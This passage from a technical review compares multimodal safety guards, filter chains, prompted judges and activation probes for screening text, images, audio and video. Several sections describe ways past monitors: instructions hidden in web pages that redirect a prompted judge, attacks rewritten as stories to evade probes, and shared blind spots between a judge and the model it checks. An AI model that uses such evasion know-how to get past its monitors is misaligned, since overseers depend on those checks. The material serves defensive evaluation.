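*GuardReasoner-Omni* classifies all three of these test sets as image-only. The 83.8% is therefore evidence that Shieldstral can recognise a harmful picture, but little evidence that it can recognise a harmful combination of picture and text. In Shieldstral's training data, a combined item was labelled "unsafe" if either half was unsafe. NVIDIA's figures suggest that combinations are much harder. Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 0.90 on VLGuard but an accuracy of only 0.55 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of image-and-text prompts.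 Every item in that set is harmful, so accuracy equals recall, and the guard missed 45% of them.

Some multimodal guards can barely judge a picture on its own. In *OmniGuard*'s tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image in all three sets safe, so its F1 was zero, although its average accuracy was 64% because most of the images were harmless. Llama Guard 4 did a little better in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, with 41% on VLGuard, 18% on UnsafeBench and 4% on LlavaGuard's set. Calvi and colleagues attribute this weakness to training centred on conversations. This is a serious limitation for retrieved material, because a photograph on a web page comes without a user request. A developer who chose Llama Guard 4 because its documentation lists image input could end up with almost no screening of standalone pictures.

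False alarms on images get less attention, but NVIDIA measured them for Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of ordinary questions about images, which it assumed were harmless. The guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of items in a set of school-science diagrams, 3% in a set of university-level problems, and 6% in DocVQA, a set of document pages. The DocVQA figure is probably the most useful one in this literature for anyone screening scans. If one page in a hundred is harmful and the guard catches 90% of those, a 6% false-positive rate means that only about 13% of the pages it flags are harmful, compared with the roughly 90% a developer would expect after testing only on the diagrams.

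### Video and audio: a strong specialist, and a missing one

*GuardReasoner-Omni* compares its model with two kinds of video specialist. One is HolmesVAU, a small detector of fights, explosions and other physical events, which scores 82.5%, 95.9% and 63.5% on three video-only sets. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni scores 89.9%, 95.9% and 69.1%, matching HolmesVAU on one set and beating it on the other two. It can also take text along with the video, which HolmesVAU cannot.

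SafeWatch, a guard of 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on a collection of more than 2 million videos, is a tougher opponent. Only accuracy figures are available for it:

| Test set | SafeWatch | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 96.4% | 89.7% |
| XD-Violence | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| FVC | 79.8% | 57.4% |

The paper describes its results as comparable to those of specialised models. That is fair for XD-Violence, but the 22-point gap on FVC is too large to call comparable. FVC is also the only one of the three datasets not used in GuardReasoner-Omni's training, so the result may be the best indication of how the guard handles unfamiliar video. The gap is more understandable given that FVC consists of user videos that fact-checkers had debunked or verified, and telling them apart often takes knowledge that isn't in the clip.

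The same experiments include something close to a filter chain. For guards that accept images but not video, the team took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, checked them separately and flagged the clip if any frame was unsafe. SafeQwen2.5-VL, a text-and-image model, scored 85.0% this way on UCF-Crime, above HolmesVAU and only five points below GuardReasoner-Omni, but it was 14 points below GuardReasoner-Omni on XD-Violence. Still frames evidently reveal a lot of violence, and a developer whose main concern is graphic content might accept the lower scores. Frames should reveal less about a harmful procedure in which each step looks innocent, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* gives this case as the reason for processing the video whole.

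Neither paper compares its model with a specialised audio guard. *OmniGuard* uses general audio models and GPT-4o as baselines. *GuardReasoner-Omni* uses one general model, Qwen3-Omni, which scores 83.6% against 86.0% for its own model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* objects to transcripts because they discard tone and background sound. But neither paper tests a speech recogniser followed by a good text guard, so we don't know how large that loss is or whether their own models avoid it.

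The audio averages also combine very different scores. Qwen3-Omni scores 99.8% on two of the five audio sets in *GuardReasoner-Omni* with no safety training, so those sets can hardly distinguish between guards. On MuTox, a collection of recordings labelled for toxic speech, the larger GuardReasoner-Omni scores 45.4%. *OmniGuard* shows the same split, with 87.8% on written prompts that a text-to-speech program read aloud and 43.7% on MuTox. Lectures, interviews and clips from the web are recordings of people, so the poor MuTox scores are the better guide to how well these guards would handle the narration on the Portuguese page.

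### Ten text samples for every image

Text dominates the training data of most of these guards. Shieldstral's 54.1 million samples consist of 45.2 million from open text datasets, 4.4 million written by a language model, and 4.5 million with images. Each sample pairs a query with a piece of content, and the team reused each passage with several queries, so there are fewer distinct items than samples.

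Images are in short supply because a language model can rewrite a harmless sentence as a harmful one but cannot do the same to a photograph. The team used this kind of rewriting to produce pairs of sentences that violate one category but not its neighbour. For images, the team added general-purpose collections, whose pictures are nearly all harmless, and used a language model to write some 2,000 differently worded questions about 14 kinds of visual harm. This makes the questions more varied but adds no harmful pictures, which must be scarcer than the figure of 4.5 million suggests.

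Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, blame such skewed data for what they call modality bias, where guards handle textual risks well and visual ones badly. To correct it, they built a balanced dataset of 29,070 text samples, 30,000 text-and-image samples and 27,954 images. Three models assigned each unsafe item to a category, and the team kept the items on which at least two agreed, which was more than 90% of them. Human reviewers checked 300 of the labels and agreed with over 90%. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to imitate.

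Yu and colleagues report that ProGuard performs about as well as large closed models at separating safe from unsafe content. It's hard to attribute this to the balanced training data, since ProGuard also has a new taxonomy and a different training method from earlier guards. Data with balanced counts can also be biased in another way. The team's source of text-and-image questions contained only unsafe queries, so they took the safe examples from a separate collection of captioned pictures. A model trained on the mixture could score well by learning to tell the two collections apart. Shieldstral's harmless photographs carry the same risk, which its developers reduced by also pairing images with near-miss questions to which the answer is "no".

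The published scores don't support a simple link between the ratio of text to multimodal training samples and performance on images. Llama Guard 4, at three to one, scores poorly on standalone images, while Shieldstral, at ten to one, scores highest. Shieldstral was trained on far more multimodal samples than ProGuard and, unlike Llama Guard 4, on images without a conversation. Both differences probably matter more than the proportion of text.

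*OmniGuard* gives another reason not to worry too much about the ratio. Its team left each format out of the safety training in turn and tested the model on the missing one. F1 fell by 3.4 points for text, 2.3 for video and 1.5 for images, and did not fall for audio. The underlying model could already process all four formats, and most of what it learned about harm from the other three carried over to the missing one. The transfer should be weakest for harms that rarely appear in more than one format. Yu and colleagues describe sexual exposure as a risk found mainly in images, and deception as one found mainly in text.

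### Is the design responsible for the scores?

Developers ran nearly all of these tests on their own models, and the models differ in much more than the number of formats they accept. They range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and some were trained on under 100,000 samples while others were trained on tens of millions. Their taxonomies also differ, which is why Meta declines to publish comparisons with competitors. This suggests that part of Llama Guard 4's low score in other teams' tests comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

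A guard model's settings can change its ranking. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which developers can count as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode). On harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 84.2% in loose mode and 76.8% in strict mode. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni scores 82.0%, so which model ranks higher depends on the mode. Calvi and colleagues average the two modes, which gives Qwen3Guard a lower score than a developer would get by choosing the better mode.

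The same model can score differently in different papers, even on a test of the same name. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 37.7% on ToxicChat in *OmniGuard* and 48.7% in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, perhaps because the teams used different prompts or portions of the set. That 11-point gap is larger than most of the leads reported in this literature. OmniGuard's image average was slightly higher in the Shieldstral team's tests than in its own developers' tests (77.6% against 74.9%), so that comparison gives no sign that the developers favoured their own model.

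A better way to isolate the design is to compare guards from a single developer, where one handles only text and another handles several formats. Meta provides such a comparison for Llama Guard 4. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, also published the figures. They cover harmful replies on an in-house test set, and the earlier guards' values follow from the changes that Meta reports:

| Input | Earlier guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
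|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | Llama Guard 3-8B | 65% → 69% | 14% → 11% | 53% → 61% |
| Seven other languages | Llama Guard 3-8B | 45% → 43% | 4% → 3% | 51% → 51% |
| One image | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 31% → 41% | 9% → 9% | 30% → 38% |
| Several images | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 41% → 61% | 10% → 9% | 35% → 52% |

On Meta's test, merging the two guards did not reduce performance in English, reduced it only slightly in other languages, and improved it on images. The comparison in the last row favours the new model, because Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image and Meta gave it just the final one. Llama Guard 4 still misses 59% of harmful replies when the conversation contains one image.

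A test outside Meta gave a different result. *GuardReasoner-Omni* compared both models on nine public sets of text prompts, and Llama Guard 4 scored lower than the text-only Llama Guard 3 on all nine, averaging 62.8% against 67.7%. On replies, it averaged 60.0% against 61.9%. The team had an interest in beating both models but no obvious reason to favour the older one. Meta's test matches the policy it trained the guards on and weights each category equally, so the merged model may fit that policy better and other policies worse. Developers with their own policies should probably give more weight to the public results.

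NVIDIA's guards allow a cleaner comparison because the multimodal Nemotron 3.5 and an earlier text-only guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, both have 4 billion parameters and the same Gemma 3 base. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports F1 scores on prompts of 87% on Aegis 2.0, 85% on WildGuard and 83% on XSTest for the text-only model. NVIDIA reports 86%, 85% and 85% for the multimodal one. Different teams ran the tests, and the training data overlap but aren't identical, but nothing in these scores suggests that adding images made the guard worse at text.

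Results from the GuardReasoner family are mixed. On text prompts, the text-only model of 8 billion parameters averages 80.8%, the 7-billion version that added images 80.0%, and the 7-billion version that added video and audio 82.0%. On replies, the average fell as formats were added, from 77.3% to 75.8% and then 75.0%. The paper concludes that covering more formats does not compromise performance on text, which holds for prompts but not quite for replies. About two-thirds of the total decline on replies comes from one test set, BeaverTails, where F1 dropped from 89% to 72%, while on Aegis 2.0 it rose from 81% to 86%. Each version also has a different base model and different training data, and either difference could explain a decline of this size as easily as the extra formats.

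## Can the frontier model itself be the judge?

Most dedicated guards are much smaller than the models they protect. A developer could instead screen content with a frontier model, in one of three ways. The simplest is to prompt the model to act as a judge, as in the GPT-4o filter that Mendu and colleagues tested on web pages. The second, open to companies that build frontier models, is to train one of them, or a closely related model, as a safety monitor. The third is to add an activation probe to the model that is already processing the content, which avoids running a second large model.

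In 2026 tests, large general models judged harmful content about as well as the best dedicated guards, and the best probes did nearly as well as prompted models on text. It is harder to tell whether a judge that resembles the answering model will fail on the same content as that model does.

### Prompted judges against dedicated guards

The broadest comparison comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, who gave general models and dedicated guards the same moderation prompt. Their collection has about 184,000 items in text, images, audio and video. The general models had no extra safety training. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

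| Model | Harmful content | Disguised harmful content | Ordinary harmless content | Harmless content with suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general, 311B) | 85.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 88.9 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (general) | 79.3 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 83.8 | 76.8 | 34.5 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B (guard) | 90.1 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
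| OmniGuard 7B (guard) | 73.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 95.7 |

The first two columns show recall and F1 averaged over many test sets, and the last two show the share of harmless items that the model correctly passed. GuardReasoner-Omni scored highest of these six on ordinary harmful content, but it flagged more than a quarter of ordinary harmless items. On the team's balanced score, which combines all these abilities with a test on blank inputs, MiMo-V2.5 came first with 91.9, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.6 and OmniGuard with 86.0.

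How well a prompted judge works depends heavily on its size. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught plenty of harmful content, but only because it flagged most items, including about two-thirds of the ordinary harmless ones. *SingGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect on eight image-and-text datasets, where Alibaba's general Qwen3-VL models averaged an F1 of 64% at 4 billion parameters, 65% at 8 billion and 82% at 235 billion.

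For the column on suspicious wording, the team paired harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions phrased like known attacks, such as requests to list the steps of an activity. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of the pairs with images and 59% of those with video. These errors matter for anyone screening web pages, because ordinary tutorials contain a lot of this language.

The test labels may slightly favour general models. The team used several large language models to relabel items whose original labels were missing or inconsistent, so a general model that makes the same mistakes as those labellers would be marked correct.

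Guard developers report results that favour guards. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tested how well models find unsafe content in another model's reasoning about images. Its own 3-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 93.1%, ahead of GPT-5 at 88.9%, on its developers' own benchmark. *OmniGuard* claims more broadly that its 3-billion-parameter version matches or beats GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B. *Omni-UBench* didn't test those two models, but the large general models it did test were well ahead of OmniGuard on harmful content. A small guard trained for one narrow task can probably still beat a frontier model at that task. But most of the general models in these comparisons are older or smaller than the best now available, so the results may understate what a frontier-model judge can do.

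A judge that does well on "safe or unsafe" may still be poor at choosing an action. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) asked models to choose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, without training for the task, had F1 scores of at most 6% on "warn" and between 18% and 27% on "review". Guards trained for two-way decisions also did badly on both actions. A document pipeline often needs the "review" option so that a human can check a doubtful page before it enters the collection. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger model would choose better.

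### A trained monitor: ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for an image generator. The monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, is a multimodal model that the company trained to reason about content policies. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which base model it started from, so it is unclear how closely the monitor resembles the model it protects.

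Separate text classifiers first check the user's request and refuse it if it violates policy. If the request passes, the monitor checks all the text and images that go into the image tool, including any picture the user wants to edit. It then checks the finished image before the user sees it. If either of the monitor's checks finds a violation, the image is blocked. The product's thinking mode can also search the web, but the card describes no separate check on the search results.

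OpenAI tested the system on prompts that it had written to produce forbidden images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, decided which images violated policy:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Recall of the monitor | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the two together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

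The monitor and the prompt check miss largely different images. In instant mode, the monitor missed 12.7% of violating images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss 2.9% of the images (0.127 × 0.228). They actually both missed 3.9%. In thinking mode, the expected figure was 12.0% and the actual figure was 12.5%. The misses probably differ because the prompt check evaluates the wording of the request and the monitor evaluates the finished image.

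Actual recall may be lower than reported, because a violating image that both the grader and the monitor classify as harmless is never counted as a violation. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for this test.

The monitor also enforces an image-specific policy on biological hazards. OpenAI added it after an expert found that a few test images, such as infographics, were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. On 772 such images, the company reports recall and precision comparable to those of its text system, but doesn't give the figures. The policy is a useful precedent for screening scans and diagrams, where the dangerous content may be technical information rather than violence or nudity.

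### MultiGuard: a small classifier inside a large model

Each layer of a transformer produces a vector for every token, and a probe reads these vectors, called activations. *MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose which layer to read. The method first circulated as OmniGuard, but it is unrelated to the reasoning guard of that name.

The idea is to find a layer where the same meaning gives similar vectors in any language. For each layer, the team calculated a universality score, or U-Score:

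U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

eᵢ is the vector for an English sentence, lᵢ the vector for its translation, and lⱼ the vector for the translation of some other sentence. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If true translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, U is 0.5. Subtracting the mismatched average is necessary because a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same vector would have a high first term without distinguishing true translations from mismatched pairs. For other formats, the team compared images with their captions and recordings with their transcripts.

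The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B for languages, layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for images, and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B for speech. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, was then trained to label the average of the vectors over all tokens as harmful or harmless, while the large model stayed unchanged. On four sets of toxic text, the chosen layer gave an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 59% to 68% for three other layers.

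MultiGuard is a single method that the team applied to three models, each with its own classifier. To cover the whole Portuguese page with one probe, a developer would need a base model that handles every format.

Verma and colleagues report accuracy gains over the strongest baseline of 11.57% on multilingual text and 20.44% on image prompts. Both are percentage points, averaged over test sets, and both need some unpacking:

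- **Text.** The 11.57-point lead is over PolyGuard, a multilingual guard. The paper's own results show that another baseline, the stricter version of NVIDIA's AegisGuard, did better than PolyGuard on average and trailed MultiGuard by only about 5 points. The tests also include 20 artificial cipher languages as well as natural ones.
- **Images.** The 20.44-point lead is over VLMGuard, which the team trained on the same data. On images paired with questions, the lead was 6.7 points. On pictures of disguised text it was 36.9, which pulls up the average. Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard did much worse on the image-and-question sets, at 47% and 18%.

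For audio, MultiGuard averaged 93.1% over nine test sets. The team knew of no other guard for harmful audio, so it compared MultiGuard's audio probe with text guards that received the same prompts in written English. On the six sets that allow this comparison, the probe averaged 93.1% and Llama Guard 3 85.4%. This is close to comparing the probe with a perfect speech recogniser followed by a text guard. However, the recordings were synthetic speech, which is easier than a real interview. The probe also did worst, at 82.0%, on a set of online comments that includes harmless ones, where the text version of MultiGuard scored 93.2%.

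On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, Verma and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for MultiGuard, 87 for Llama Guard 3 and 4.85 for DuoGuard, the fastest baseline. MultiGuard was about 120 times faster than DuoGuard, but its time covers only the small classifier, since the answering model has to process the prompt anyway. A developer who ran a 70-billion-parameter model only to get its activations would lose this speed advantage. The method also requires access to those activations, so customers of a closed model cannot build their own probe.

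Nearly all of the image tests measure recall, because their items are harmful. *Omni-UBench* rebuilt MultiGuard on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and also measured false positives. The rebuilt probe passed 96% of ordinary harmless content, but it flagged 84% of harmless images with suspicious wording and 90% of texts in which the team replaced every word with a meaningless placeholder. The original MultiGuard may do better on its own base models, but these results suggest that a probe can learn the style or format of its harmful training examples instead of their meaning. A developer should therefore test it on blank and harmless inputs before trusting a high recall.

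### What makes a probe work on long inputs

Averaging over tokens is a serious weakness when two sentences matter in a long document. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind, using requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design is the linear probe:

f(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

The probe gives each token j in a text S the score wᵀxⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's activation vector and w is a vector of learned weights. It then averages the scores over all n tokens to get f(S), and flags the text if σ(f(S) + b) exceeds a threshold. Here b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

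Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and b is zero. In a 40-token message, the average is (100 − 20)/40 = 2, which converts to 0.88, so the probe flags the message at a threshold of 0.5. In a 1,000-token page with the same passage, the average is (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, which converts to 0.29, so the probe does not flag the page.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. This helps, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens the harmful passage may still receive too little weight. The team's MultiMax probe doesn't average. It takes the highest token score from each of several scoring heads and adds them up, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal. But a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless token with an abnormally high score. The team selected a design that takes a weighted average within every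 window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful passage averages 5 however long the page is, while a single odd token is averaged with nine ordinary ones.

The long test inputs ran to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request placed at the start, at the end or near the end:

| Classifier | Miss rate on long attacks | False-positive rate on long harmless inputs | Overall weighted error |
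|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The ten-token window probe was trained only on shorter inputs, so its design accounts for most of the improvement. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

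The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The paper claims that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but in its results table both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro do better than every probe. The margins are small and the error bars wide, so it is fairer to say that the probes perform comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The paper also tests a cascade that sends doubtful cases to a prompted model.

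This is better evidence for document screening than most chat tests provide, because the probe has to find a short passage in a very long text. But the passage is still a request, and the main tests cover only text and one kind of harm. A harmful paragraph in a report, or a harmful label in a diagram, might produce different activations from a harmful request.

### The case for using the same model

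In a filter chain, the text filter misses anything that OCR drops from a scanned table, but the answering model may still read it in the image. A probe on the answering model avoids this problem because it reads the same activations that the model uses to write its answer. A prompted copy of the model does nearly as well, provided the developer gives the copy the same files, at the same resolution and with the same video frames.

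Using the frontier model as the judge also removes the gap in ability between guard and model. A small guard may pass content that the frontier model behind it can decode. When *Omni-UBench* tested harmful text disguised by ciphers, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni caught none of it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of it.

The shared model can't reliably judge content it doesn't understand. MultiGuard caught only 0.4% of images containing text in one common encoding, presumably because its base model could not decode the text. This matters less if the answering model can't use the content either, but the system might still pass the file to a person who can.

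I find the argument convincing about access, but a judge can receive the same content as the answering model and still fail to recognise it as harmful.

### Shared blind spots

Like a second filter in a chain, a judge adds little protection if it fails on most of the same items as the answering model, and none if it fails on all of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A judge from another developer should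 therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve. Neither study tested content moderation, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Guards from different developers often reach different decisions, as *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found when it used Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 to label requests and replies. Some of this disagreement comes from different policies, so it doesn't prove that the guards' mistakes are independent. For images, the team kept only the labels on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed, which removes many errors but not those that both OpenAI models make.

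One reply is to run the judge as a separate call, so that it assesses the material afresh. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives this some support. It found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. A separate call should therefore help when the judge checks the model's own answer, but much less when it checks a retrieved page, which already comes from outside. Nor can a separate call restore a detail that the image encoder lost. To catch that detail, a developer needs a different model or a different view of the content, as in OpenAI's combination of prompt and image checks.

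### Refusals and hidden instructions

General models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a prompted judge might refuse to discuss the page it should classify. *Omni-UBench* reports no refusal rates, so it's hard to say how common this is. If the judge refuses, the system should hold the page or send it to another filter, as it should when a verdict is missing in a chain. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they automated a search for prompts that evade safeguards. Their scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the search found prompts so long that they crashed the server. A probe can't refuse because it only computes a number, and a monitor trained to classify harmful content should refuse less often than a general model.

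Instructions hidden in the content are a more serious problem. A web page can contain text addressed to whatever model reads it, and a prompted judge may follow that text instead of the policy. *Omni-UBench* suggests that adversarial prompts tend to distract general models and that training helps. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B on safety data raised its score on disguised and adversarial content from 67.7 to 88.9. But its score on harmless content with suspicious wording fell from 81.7 to 65.3, so the training also made it more likely to flag harmless instructions.

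Probes don't follow instructions, but wording still changes the activations they read. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, neither the ten-token window probe nor Gemini 2.5 Flash was reliably harder to fool. Each missed 8.6% of plain short attacks. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. On a list of known evasion methods, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

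Running the judge as a separate call can at least limit the damage from a hidden instruction. The developer gives the judge no tools and no access to the user's conversation, and software accepts only a fixed label from it, because a written explanation might repeat the harmful passage or the instruction. The instruction can then change the verdict, but it cannot make the judge send a message, open a file or pass text to the answering model. The judge can still wrongly return "safe", so the answering model needs its own protection against instructions in retrieved text.

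### A probe works only after reading begins

A chain or a separate judge can reject a page before the answering model receives it, but a probe can classify the page only after the model has processed at least part of it. By then, the content is already in the model's context.

For a simple question and answer, a model processes its input before it writes the first word of a reply, so software can wait for the probe's score before letting the reply begin. If the probe raises an alarm, the system can stop before the user sees anything and start again without the bad page. Removing one bad page from a set of ten is harder, because the activations for later pages also reflect the earlier ones. The system has to work out which page caused the alarm and reprocess the pages that followed it.

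The delay is riskier for an agent that alternates between reading pages and taking actions. The developer would have to hold every action until the probe had scored the latest page. Kramár and colleagues monitored only inputs and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a response. A cautious developer could run each page through a separate copy of the model, with no tools and no conversation, and let the probe score it there. This keeps the page away from the working model until it has passed, but it requires an extra run of the large model, which probes are meant to avoid.

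## Which design leaves fewer gaps between text, images, audio and video?

Harmful content that arrives in several formats can get past a design in three ways. The first is a coverage gap, where no filter checks one of the formats. The second is a consistency gap, where a filter catches a passage in one format but misses it in another. The third, joint risk, is harder to detect because the pieces are harmful only in combination.

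A complete chain does better on coverage, since most unified guards accept neither audio nor video. A unified guard can do better on joint risk, but only if its developers trained it on such cases. There is too little evidence on consistency to prefer either design.

### Formats that no filter checks

A chain covers whatever formats the developer has connected filters for, while a unified guard covers only the inputs it was built to accept, often a narrower range than the word "multimodal" suggests. The table combines details from NVIDIA, *Shieldstral* and *SingGuard* with those given earlier for the other guards.

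| Guard | Formats | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | Text, images | One image, resized to 896 by 896 pixels; context of 128,000 tokens; training in 12 languages |
| Shieldstral | Text, images | One image; tests in up to 28 languages |
| SingGuard | Text, images | Several images; training text in Chinese and English, partly translated into other languages |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text, images | Several images; Meta's tests covered eight languages |
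| OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni | Text, images, audio, video | F1 below 50% on recordings of toxic speech |

Only OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni could process every format on the Portuguese page. With any of the others, the developer would still need converters for the narrated clip. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes audio, video and multi-page documents as out of scope for its guard. Portuguese isn't among the guard's twelve languages either. Vietnamese and Russian are also missing from the list, but the guard did about as well in them as in the languages it was trained on.

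A guard model can accept a format and still handle some inputs in that format poorly. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Shrinking it to 896 by 896 leaves a lowercase letter in 10-point type about five pixels tall, so the page may count as screened even though the guard could not read its footnotes. Long text has a similar problem. Nemotron 3.5 accepts 128,000 tokens, but Singh and colleagues capped its training sequences at 8,000, so good results on short inputs don't guarantee good results on a long report.

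Developers can close a coverage gap in a chain by adding a component, but only if someone notices the gap. In both designs, the software should therefore report "not screened" rather than "safe" for any part of the input that no model can process.

### The same content in a different format

A developer could test consistency by presenting the same few hundred harmful passages as plain text, scans and recordings, then comparing the guard's recall across the three formats. No published test appears to do this with all three. The closest result for speech comes from MultiGuard, whose accuracy on online comments was 11 points lower for synthetic speech than for text. MultiGuard used different base models for speech and text, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

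Evidence suggests that image screening depends heavily on the type of harm. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested how image-editing systems treat unsafe images. In the sexual category, GPT allowed 60.4% of safe images and 14.8% of unsafe ones, and Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. In the hate category, GPT allowed 65.9% of safe images and 68.1% of unsafe ones, so its decisions barely depended on whether the image was hateful. The paper's explanation is that classifiers for sexual images have been in use for more than a decade, while whether an image is hateful depends more on context. These are editing systems rather than guards, and they may combine several filters.

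Dedicated guards can be just as uneven. In *SingGuard*'s image tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.83 on pornography, 0.19 on violence and 0.003 on weapons. A developer who tested it only on pornography would think it screened images well. Llama Guard 4 was more even, with 0.85, 0.67 and 0.66 on the same three categories, in that order.

One advantage of a chain that converts everything to text is that its text filter gives the same verdict on the same words, whether they were typed, scanned or spoken, as long as the OCR output and the transcript are exact. Any inconsistency comes from the converters. A unified guard encodes written text and scans differently, so it may score them differently even when the scan is perfectly legible. Developers can train the guard to reduce this difference. Singh and colleagues say that 99% of the images in their human-labelled training data are real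 photographs or text on a plain background, and the text images should help the guard recognise a harmful sentence in a picture. They don't report how closely its verdicts on such images match its verdicts on the same words as written text.

In a consistency test, recall on the worst format matters most. If a guard catches 90% of harmful passages as text and 60% as scans, its recall on an even mixture is 75%, but someone who wants to evade it will upload scans, where its recall is 60%.

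### Why separate verdicts fail on joint risk

Some joint risks are beyond any chain that scores the picture and the text separately, however accurate its filters are. Take picture *a*, a jar of honey, and picture *b*, a tin of infant formula made from cow's milk. Caption *c* is "Suitable for a three-month-old baby" and caption *d* is "Suitable for anyone with a milk allergy". Honey can cause botulism in infants, and the formula contains milk protein, so two of the four pairings are dangerous:

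| | *c*: three-month-old baby | *d*: milk allergy |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: honey | Harmful | Harmless |
| *b*: milk-based formula | Harmless | Harmful |

Neither picture is harmful alone, and neither caption is.

Suppose a chain's image filter gives each picture a score s and its text filter gives each caption a score t. The chain combines the scores with a rule F(s, t) and flags the pairing when F(s, t) reaches a threshold θ. The only assumption is that F never falls when either score rises. This holds for rules that flag a pairing when either score is high, rules that require both to be high, and plain or weighted averages.

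One of the two pictures must score at least as high as the other, so there are two cases:

- If s(a) ≥ s(b), consider caption *d*. The chain has to flag the formula with *d*, so F(s(b), t(d)) ≥ θ. Replacing the formula with the honey cannot lower the result, so F(s(a), t(d)) ≥ θ too. The chain wrongly flags honey for someone with a milk allergy.
- If s(b) ≥ s(a), consider caption *c*. The chain has to flag the honey with *c*, so F(s(a), t(c)) ≥ θ. Replacing the honey with the formula cannot lower the result, so F(s(b), t(c)) ≥ θ too. The chain wrongly flags formula for a baby.

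Either way, a chain that catches both harmful pairings also flags a harmless one. Raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarm lets a harmful pairing through. Better filters don't help, because this is true whatever scores they give.

The assumption about F is hard to drop. Without it, the chain would sometimes treat a page as safer because its picture looked more dangerous. Such a rule can solve this example in theory, because if *a* and *c* both scored 0.1, and *b* and *d* both scored 0.9, the chain could flag any pairing whose scores matched. But the scores would be codes for particular products and captions rather than estimates of harm, and the developer would need a new code for every new combination.

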